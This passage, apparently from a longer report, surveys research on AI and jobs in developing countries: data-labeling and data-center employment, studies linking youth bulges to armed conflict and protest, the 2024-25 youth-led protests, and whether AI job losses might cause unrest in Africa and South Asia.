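Other digital projects did worse. Peru gave laptops to pupils in rural primary schools, but a randomized study of more than 300 schools found no gain in maths or reading after 15 months. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten gave farmers in 100 villages a text-message service with crop prices and weather forecasts, and found no significant effect on the prices the farmers received. Laptops didn't help pupils learn without good teaching, and farmers who knew the price in a distant market often still had to sell locally.

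AI advice is more like the price service than M-Pesa, because it is useful only if the person can act on it, whereas a transfer is useful as soon as it arrives. AI has an advantage over Peru's laptops because it can explain a mistake to a pupil, and the tutoring trials found gains.

Internet access itself has a better record on jobs. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the arrival of undersea cables in Africa in the late 2000s and early 2010s. When fast internet reached an area, the share of people in work rose by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the countries and surveys used, and people with little schooling gained too. New firms opened and some exported more. These results are a stronger argument for spending on internet connections than any estimate of the effects of using AI over them.

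### Work in the AI supply chain

Building AI also creates jobs. Of these, data labeling employs the most people with modest qualifications. Nasscom estimated that about 70,000 Indians did this work around 2020, generating $250 million a year in revenue, or about $3,600 per worker. It forecast up to 1 million workers by 2030, many of them part-time. That forecast predates ChatGPT and the automation of much simple labeling.

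Pay for data labeling can be very low. In 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour, so at most 16 percent of the fee reached the workers as take-home pay. Sama said the fee also covered its other costs.

Start-ups and data centers pay better but employ few people. Sub-Saharan Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data-center capacity, and only 5 percent of its centers can run AI. In 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a typical large center employed about 1,700 people during construction and 157 afterward. Data centers also compete with homes and factories for electricity. In *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) urge governments to plan data centers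 and the power grid together.

The table compares these jobs with the number of people reaching working age each year, about 24 million in India and 33 million in Sub-Saharan Africa. The start-up and data-center rows are illustrative.

| Work | Jobs | Equivalent in people reaching working age |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeling in India, around 2020 | 70,000 | One day in India |
| Data labeling in India, forecast for 2030 | Up to 1 million | 15 days in India |
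| 1,000 African AI start-ups with 50 staff each | 50,000 | 13 hours in Sub-Saharan Africa |
| 100 large African data centers, after construction | 15,700 | 4 hours in Sub-Saharan Africa |

Brookings' *Foresight Africa 2026* (2026) gives a smaller figure for Africa, with 12 million young people entering the labor market each year, but it also projects 740 million more people of working age by 2050, or about 30 million a year. Even with the smaller figure, the African equivalents in the table would be only about three times as long.

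Making hardware could employ far more people. Developing countries produce about half of the world's exports of goods used to build AI systems. China leads, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Vietnam's electronics industry employs more than a million people, although most of its products are unrelated to AI. Developing countries have long exported manufactured goods, and AI has increased demand for them. So far this demand has mostly benefited countries that already had electronics factories. The World Bank says that South Asia has had little part in this trade, and that Africa mainly supplies minerals, which bring in foreign currency, though modern mines employ few people.

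## Studies of youth bulges and political violence

In May 2026, World Bank president Ajay Banga told a technology conference in Singapore that young people without jobs in developing countries could become a "ticking time bomb", with severe unrest and illegal migration (GovInsider, *Job creation should be a priority for all, says World Bank*, 2026). That September, South Korean president Lee Jae Myung told the UN General Assembly that AI risked deepening inequality and making young people more anxious (IANS, *At UNGA leaders call for education, jobs to harness youth*, 2026).

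Armed conflict is more common in countries where a large share of adults are young. Researchers have found much less support for the idea that unemployment is the reason.

### Why a large young generation might turn to violence

In *A Clash of Generations*, a 2012 review for the United Nations, Urdal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo writes that most explanations of the link between youth bulges and political violence rest on either opportunity or motive.

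People who emphasize opportunity argue that young people join rebel groups when they have little to lose. A rebel commander must offer more to a man earning $8 a day in a factory than to one earning $2 a day picking cotton. The economist Paul Collier suggested that a large young generation makes rebels cheaper to recruit, because commanders can choose from many people with few other ways to earn a living. People born into unusually large generations also tend to earn less than those born into small ones, since more of them compete for the same jobs.

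People who emphasize motive argue that young people fight because they are angry that too many of them are competing for school places and jobs, often under governments that give them no say. Graduates may be the most disappointed. The political scientist Nazli Choucri argued in 1974 that unemployment among educated young people is one of the most destabilizing problems a government can face.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about education. If opportunity matters most, schooling should reduce violence, because educated people earn more and have more to lose. If motive matters most, a country that produces many more graduates than good jobs could become less stable. In practice, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a poor young man can be recruited for little money and also has reasons to be angry.

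### Youth bulges and armed conflict

Urdal (2006), in an earlier article also called *A Clash of Generations*, tested the link between youth bulges and armed conflict using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. He counted fighting inside a country as an armed conflict if it killed at least 25 people in a year. He measured the youth bulge as the number of people aged 15 to 24 divided by everyone aged 15 or over. After he allowed for income, democracy and earlier conflicts, each extra percentage point in the youth bulge raised the risk of a new conflict by more than 4 percent.

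These increases multiply. Urdal estimates that the risk is 150 percent higher where young people make up 35 percent of adults than in countries with an age structure like that of most rich countries, where they make up about 15 percent. That implies about 4.7 percent per point:

relative risk = 1.047^(difference in youth share, in percentage points)

1.047^20 ≈ 2.5

Population projections suggest that people aged 15 to 24 will make up about 32 percent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2035 and about 19 percent in South Asia excluding Pakistan. By this formula, age structure alone would make a new conflict about 80 percent more likely in an average Sub-Saharan African country than in an average South Asian one.

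War would still be unlikely in any given year. If a country where 15 percent of adults were young had a 2 percent chance of a new conflict each year, the chance would be about 5 percent if 35 percent were young. The youth share of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa has also stopped rising, although the number of young people is still growing. Urdal's results therefore give little reason to expect age structure to make the next decade more violent there than the last.

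Using data for 1984–95, Urdal also found more terrorism and rioting in countries with youth bulges. But the economy mattered less than the time-bomb argument implies. If youth bulges led to conflict mainly because of unemployment, they should be more dangerous when the economy shrinks. According to a summary by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, poor economic growth strengthened the link between youth bulges and terrorism, but not their link to armed conflict or riots. Growth is only a rough measure of young people's prospects, though, especially where it creates few jobs.

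### Why the denominator matters

Two of the best-known studies of civil war found no effect of youth bulges. Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) studied wars between 1960 and 1999, and James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied wars between 1945 and 1999. Both pairs measured youth bulges by dividing the number of people aged 15 to 24 by the whole population, including children.

Suppose two countries each have 100 people.

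| | Under 15 | Aged 15–24 | 25 or over | Youth share of whole population | Youth share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High birth rate | 45 | 20 | 35 | 20% | 36% |
| Falling birth rate | 25 | 20 | 55 | 20% | 27% |

Collier and Hoeffler would have treated these two countries as equally young. By Urdal's measure, the first has a much larger youth bulge, and its predicted risk of conflict under the formula is more than 50 percent higher than the second's. Many Sub-Saharan African countries resemble the first, while Iran and Libya looked more like the second in 2000, after steep falls in their birth rates.

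Urdal argues that young people should be compared with adults because they compete with older workers for jobs and influence, not with small children. Staveteig (2005), in *Relative cohort size and the risk of civil war, 1961-2001*, also thinks poor measurement is a likely reason for the contradictory findings, and prefers to compare young adults with older workers.

But the youth share of adults is also high wherever birth rates have been high, so it may partly measure other problems of fast-growing poor countries, such as crowded land and schools. Urdal and Bo Malmberg's study of 175 countries from 1950 to 2007 supports this. Youth bulges were strongly linked to new conflicts where the number of children was growing fast, but the link was slightly negative, and could have been due to chance, where birth rates had fallen quickly.

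The countries where youth bulges are most strongly linked to war are mostly not the ones about to receive a demographic dividend. Much of South Asia, where birth rates have fallen, faces less danger from its large young generation than Nigeria or Niger does.

The studies also defined war differently. Collier and Hoeffler, like Fearon and Laitin, counted only wars with at least 1,000 deaths, so a small insurgency could appear in Urdal's data but not in theirs. A youth bulge might help start many small conflicts without making a large war much more likely.

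Urdal and Malmberg used their model to forecast that the risk of conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa would fall by about 40 percent by 2050 as populations aged. The first part of that period has been discouraging. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving a government worldwide in 2024, more than in any earlier year since 1946. Age structure changes slowly, and other causes can easily outweigh it for a decade or more.

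### Do larger young generations cause conflict?

Poverty, bad government and war can cause violence and also keep birth rates high, so comparisons between countries can wrongly attribute the violence to a large youth population. *Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict* (Flückiger and Ludwig, 2017) gets around this problem by using past droughts in Sub-Saharan Africa, since today's politics can't have caused a drought 17 years ago. Ludwig had shown in an earlier paper that rainfall affects infant deaths, and therefore the number of teenagers years later.

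"Youth Bulges and Civil Conflict: Causal Evidence from Sub-Saharan Africa" estimates that a 1 percent increase in the number of people aged 15 to 19 raises the chance that a country has a civil conflict in a given year by 2.3 percentage points, and the chance that a new one starts by 1.2 points. The effect was on small conflicts. The paper found no effect for people aged 10 to 14 or 20 to 24.

This is good evidence that the size of a young generation matters, but it only partly fits the jobs explanation. People in their early twenties are more likely than teenagers to be looking for permanent work, so a job shortage should have produced an effect in that group too. A drought can also leave surviving children poorer or less healthy, which might affect their behavior years later. The estimate comes from small differences in generation size, so multiplying it by ten would not reliably predict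 the effect of a 10 percent larger generation.

Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2020), in *Population and Conflict*, studied population growth rather than age structure. From the 1940s, new drugs, insecticides and public health measures cut deaths from infectious disease across the world. Deaths fell most, and populations grew fastest, in the countries where these diseases had killed the most people. Acemoglu and his co-authors used these differences to estimate how population growth affected conflict between the 1940s and the 1980s. The average increase in population, close to a doubling, led to about 4.2 more years of civil war in the 1980s than in the 1940s.

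Their explanation is that people fight over land and other natural resources when these become scarce. Suppose that output depends on land and labor, and that workers receive 60 percent of it and landowners 40 percent. If the number of workers doubles while land and technology stay the same, a standard production function gives:

wage = 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.76 of its old level

income from each acre = 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 times its old level

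Land is now worth about 50% more, and a worker who stops farming to fight loses about 25% less. If better methods raise output enough, wages don't fall and the pressure to fight is weaker. The historical record fits this model. Faster population growth led to more conflict in countries whose economies grew slowly, but not in those that grew quickly. It increased only conflicts related to natural resources. In Mexico, places where malaria control had raised the population most had more violent protests in the 1960s, especially during droughts.

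The study includes few African countries, because most lack records of deaths by disease from the 1940s. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite Markus Brückner, who separately studied 37 Sub-Saharan countries and estimated that a 5 percent larger population raised the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points. Better health also changes schooling and age structure. Acemoglu and his co-authors found that these changes didn't explain their results, but they advised caution. The part about slow growth is the most relevant to AI. If AI raises output on African farms, it could relieve the pressure that these economists blame for conflict, even if it creates no jobs.

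### Labor markets, schooling and cities

A few researchers have looked directly at young people's chances of finding work. Apolte and Gerling (2015), in *Youth bulges, insurrections, and politico-economic institutions*, model a young person who divides her time between a job and a rebel movement. If labor-market rules or a lack of employers keep her out of regular work, she loses less by joining the rebels. Apolte and Gerling conclude that, apart from spontaneous riots, a youth bulge alone is a poor predictor of violence.

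They later tested the model on 135 countries, excluding rich OECD members. Rising unemployment increased the risk of conflict more where the young generation was large. An extra point of unemployment growth raised the yearly chance of a new conflict by about 0.6 percentage points more in a country with a fairly large young generation than in an average one. In democracies, the effect nearly disappeared. This test is the best cross-country support for the time-bomb claim because it combines age structure and unemployment. But official unemployment figures are unreliable in countries where most people work informally, and those countries have the largest youth bulges.

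The evidence on education is mixed. Bilal Barakat and Urdal studied 120 countries between 1970 and 2000 and found that large groups of young men raised the risk of conflict most where few men had secondary schooling. They found no sign that rapid growth in secondary or higher education made conflict more likely. Schooling didn't seem to reduce the risk in countries that depended mainly on farming, perhaps because few jobs there rewarded it.

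Hannes Weber's *Age structure and political violence*, which covers 183 countries between 1996 and 2015, suggests the opposite. Political violence often increased where large groups of young men reached adulthood while secondary and higher education was expanding, even if youth unemployment was low, though strong labor markets generally reduced the danger. Weber also warns that the link between youth and violence depends on the choice of statistical model. The two studies cover different years and kinds of violence, so both could be right. Schooling may discourage young men from joining rebel armies while making riots more likely.

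Most office jobs are in cities, so it is useful to know whether young cities are more violent. Urdal and Kristian Hoelscher collected data on events ranging from strikes to terrorism in 55 large cities in Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006. Cities with a larger share of young men generally had no more violence or peaceful protest than other cities. Urdal and Hoelscher had no good measure of poverty or exclusion within each city, so the study can't rule out an effect among unemployed graduates.

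Urdal's earlier study of 27 Indian states found more armed conflict in states with larger youth bulges, particularly where men greatly outnumbered women. States with larger youth bulges also had more rioting between Hindus and Muslims where urban inequality was high. A large young generation seems to matter most in Indian states that also have some other division.

### Revolutions, democracy and repression

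The demographer Richard Cincotta divides civil conflicts into revolutions, in which rebels want to take over the government, and separatist wars, in which they want their region to secede. In *Separatist Conflicts Persist, While Revolutions Just “Age Away”* (2018), he found that revolutionary conflicts became much less likely once a country's median age passed about 25, while separatist conflicts continued at almost any median age. India's median age is about 29, which suggests that revolution there is fairly unlikely but is little help in predicting separatist violence in Kashmir. In most of Sub-Saharan Africa, the median age is under 20, well below 25.

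Young populations can also help bring down dictators, but they may make democracies less likely to last. *Demographic and Political Transitions* (2024) reports that a larger share of young people makes democratic improvement more likely, especially during recessions. The study used earlier birth rates in neighboring countries and past climate to isolate the effect of age structure, and found that riots may be one way young populations bring about this change. In *Half a Chance*, Cincotta argues that democratic gains made in countries with youth bulges "face unfavorable odds". Weber found in 2013 that democracies with many young men were more likely to become dictatorships.

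Governments may also use violence first. *Guest Post by Ragnhild Nordås* summarizes a study of 154 countries from 1976 to 2000 by Nordås and Christian Davenport. Governments of countries with youth bulges arrested, tortured and killed more of their opponents, even when nobody was protesting, in both democracies and dictatorships. Nordås and Davenport think governments expect trouble from the young and try to prevent it.

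Their result makes the phrase "time bomb" somewhat risky. Banga uses it to argue for jobs, but a president who believes it could spend the money on police instead.

### Does work keep people out of armed groups?

The best experiment comes from Liberia, where Christopher Blattman, who also ran the factory trial in Ethiopia, and Jeannie Annan studied 1,123 men whom a charity considered likely to cause trouble after the country's civil wars. Their average age was 30. More than 70 percent were former fighters, and nearly half earned some of their income from illegal work such as unlicensed mining. J-PAL, a network that promotes randomized trials, summarizes the study in *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*.

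Blattman and Annan offered 640 of the men, chosen at random, three to four months of farm training, with counseling, meals and about $125 worth of tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the program, men with an offer farmed about three hours more a week than the comparison group, which farmed 12. They spent about three fewer hours a week, or 18 percent less time, on illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping. Farming seems to have replaced illegal work almost hour for hour, but men with an offer were no more likely than the comparison group to give up illegal work completely.

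When fighting broke out in neighboring Ivory Coast after a disputed election, commanders looked for Liberian mercenaries, so the trial could also measure recruitment for a real war. Few men in either group were interested, but men in the program took part in about 20 percent fewer recruitment activities, such as talking to a commander, and were 40 percent less likely to say they would fight for $1,000.

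Because of a supply problem, about a third of the trainees didn't receive all of their supplies and were promised cash later instead. They cut their illegal work by 32 percent, compared with 15 percent for those who had received everything, and they also had less contact with recruiters. They probably stayed home because they didn't want to miss the payment. Expected income may therefore do more to keep men out of militias than tools they already have.

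The program had no effect on what the men thought about violence or democracy, which suggests that it changed what they had to lose rather than how angry they were. This supports the opportunity explanation, at least for rural former fighters. The program cost about $1,275 a person. Offering it to everyone who reaches working age in Sub-Saharan Africa would cost about $42 billion a year, so such programs make more sense for people at high risk of fighting than for a whole generation.

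Evidence from places already at war is less favorable to the theory that jobs keep men from fighting. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel*, compared unemployment in different parts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with attacks on government and allied forces and with killings of civilians. They found fewer attacks where more people were out of work.

Berman and colleagues considered several reasons, including that soldiers' checkpoints may reduce attacks while also damaging local business, and that poor people may be willing to sell the army information about insurgents for less money. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) notes that the researchers didn't rule out unemployed men joining insurgencies, but that other forces seem to hide the effect. Their study counts the attacks in a district, not the people who carried them out. A small group can carry out many attacks,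 so an insurgency may not need many recruits.

Sudden falls in income offer a closer comparison with what AI might do. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that when world coffee prices fell, violence in Colombia's civil war rose more in districts that grew more coffee, where the fall cut wages. When oil prices rose, violence rose in oil-producing districts, where there was more money to steal. In Mexico, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima found that the loss of factory jobs to Chinese competition increased drug trafficking and killings, particularly in places where large trafficking gangs already operated.

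These studies show that losing export income can lead to violence in places where armed groups are already hiring. The Mexican killings weren't political, though, and in both countries most of the people who lost income had little schooling.

### The youth-led protests of 2024 and 2025

Young people led large protests in at least nine developing countries in 2024 and 2025. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) argue in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that corruption was the protests' main theme, although many of these countries also had weak economies and high youth unemployment. The table shows what started some of the protests and what followed.

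| Country | What started the protests | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | A bill to raise taxes | Dozens died; the president withdrew the bill |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | Hundreds died; the prime minister fled to India |
| Indonesia, 2025 | Housing allowances for members of parliament | Clashes with police; rioters burned government buildings |
| Nepal, 2025 | A ban on social media and anger at politicians' rich children | Dozens died; the government fell |
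| Madagascar, 2025 | Water and power cuts | The army took power |
| Morocco, 2025 | Poor hospitals and schools | Police arrested thousands |

Jobs were the immediate cause only in Bangladesh, where the dispute was about who would get them. The government had reserved 30 percent of civil service posts for families of people who fought in the 1971 war of independence. About 400,000 graduates were competing for some 3,000 posts a year.

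Unemployment could still explain why so many people joined the protests elsewhere. Youth unemployment was about 20 percent in Nepal and 35 percent in Morocco. A politician's son showing off a luxury watch is more infuriating to someone who has spent two years looking for work. Farzanegan and Witthuhn (2017), in *Corruption and political stability*, similarly found that corruption made governments less stable only where people aged 15 to 24 were more than about 20 percent of adults. Their data covered more than 100 countries from 1984 to 2012. India's share is close to that level and falling, while the share in nearly all of Sub-Saharan Africa is well above it.

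Looking only at countries that had protests can't show how much unemployment mattered. South Africa, where about 60 percent of young people in the labor force are out of work, had no comparable uprising in those two years. Serbia, which has one of the oldest populations in the world, did have one after a railway station roof collapsed in 2024 and killed more than a dozen people. Neither a youth bulge nor high unemployment is enough to predict a mass protest.

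Kumove and Dyrstad (2025), in *Do Youth Bulges Affect Voting and Protesting*, found that young people in African countries protest more and vote less than middle-aged people. Their simulations therefore predict more protest and lower turnout as the young share of the population grows. *Non-Violent, but Still Dangerous* reports that countries with more young adults have less peaceful protest in a simple comparison, but more once the researchers adjust for income and other differences.

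Studies of civil war leave out some of the worst violence that young people have suffered recently. Urdal's data would not include a massacre of unarmed protesters, because an armed conflict requires fighting between two armed sides. In Tanzania, a crackdown on young protesters after the October 2025 election killed more than a thousand people. Many organizers of the 2025 protests called for peaceful marches, and much of the violence by protesters followed violence by the police, though crowds also burned down Nepal's parliament.

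Chenoweth and Cebul studied 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 that tried to remove a government or win independence. Campaigns in which more than half of the front-line participants were young succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent where fewer than a tenth were. Only 32 percent of the campaigns between those extremes succeeded, so success did not rise steadily with the share of young participants. Large campaigns that are already winning may also attract more young people.

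Chenoweth and Cebul cite a study that found no link between young people's participation in protests and later improvements in youth unemployment. If that pattern holds, countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal could face new protests within a few years.

### What AI could change

People with jobs exposed to AI are mostly educated and live in cities, so they have much more in common with protesters than with people who join rebel armies. Paasonen and Urdal (2016), in *Youth Bulges, Exclusion and Instability*, report that participants in the 2011 Arab Spring protests were the youngest and most educated. If AI takes entry-level office jobs in Lagos or Karachi, protest is a much more likely result than civil war.

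Nobody seems to have tested whether job losses from AI lead to unrest in a young country. The nearest evidence on machines comes from Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth's study of the Captain Swing riots in 1830s England, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines that did their winter work. Parishes with more machines had more riots. Caprettini and Voth used soil type, which affected whether the machines were useful, to show that the machines were a cause. Riots were less common where workers could find other jobs nearby.

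Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people in Western Europe who were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Automation can therefore affect politics, but this finding concerns voting rather than violence, and unemployed Europeans receive benefits that few Africans or South Asians can get.

AI is a harder target for rioters than threshing machines were. Companies have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people, and a graduate who never gets an interview rarely knows whether software is the reason. The protests of 2024 and 2025 usually began over a visible government action or failure, such as a tax increase or a failure to supply water.

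AI could still make protests of this kind more likely. If private companies hire fewer graduates, more of them will compete for government posts, and disputes like the one in Bangladesh will matter to more people. If a country earns less from exported services, its government may have to raise taxes or cut spending, as the Kenyan government tried to do. In either case, people would probably blame the government rather than AI, so surveys of protesters' complaints could miss AI's role.

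Researchers could test whether AI causes unrest by comparing cities. If it does, protests should have increased more after 2022 in cities where many people had worked in call centers or software, such as Cebu in the Philippines, than in similar cities with few such jobs. Researchers would also have to rule out national causes, such as an election or higher fuel prices.

AI looks much less likely to cause violence on the scale of civil war, partly because the countries where it threatens the most jobs usually aren't the ones whose age structure makes war most likely. India and the Philippines export the most office work, but their birth rates have fallen a lot. Niger, Chad and Mali have some of the world's youngest populations, but they have very few office jobs that AI could replace, and farm incomes matter far more there.

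Pakistan is an important exception. About 30 percent of its adults are aged 15 to 24, many educated young people sell software and freelance work abroad, and the government is already fighting insurgents. But the fighting is mostly in Balochistan and near the Afghan border, where few people have office jobs. If foreign orders for software fell, graduates would still be more likely to protest in Lahore than to join an insurgency.
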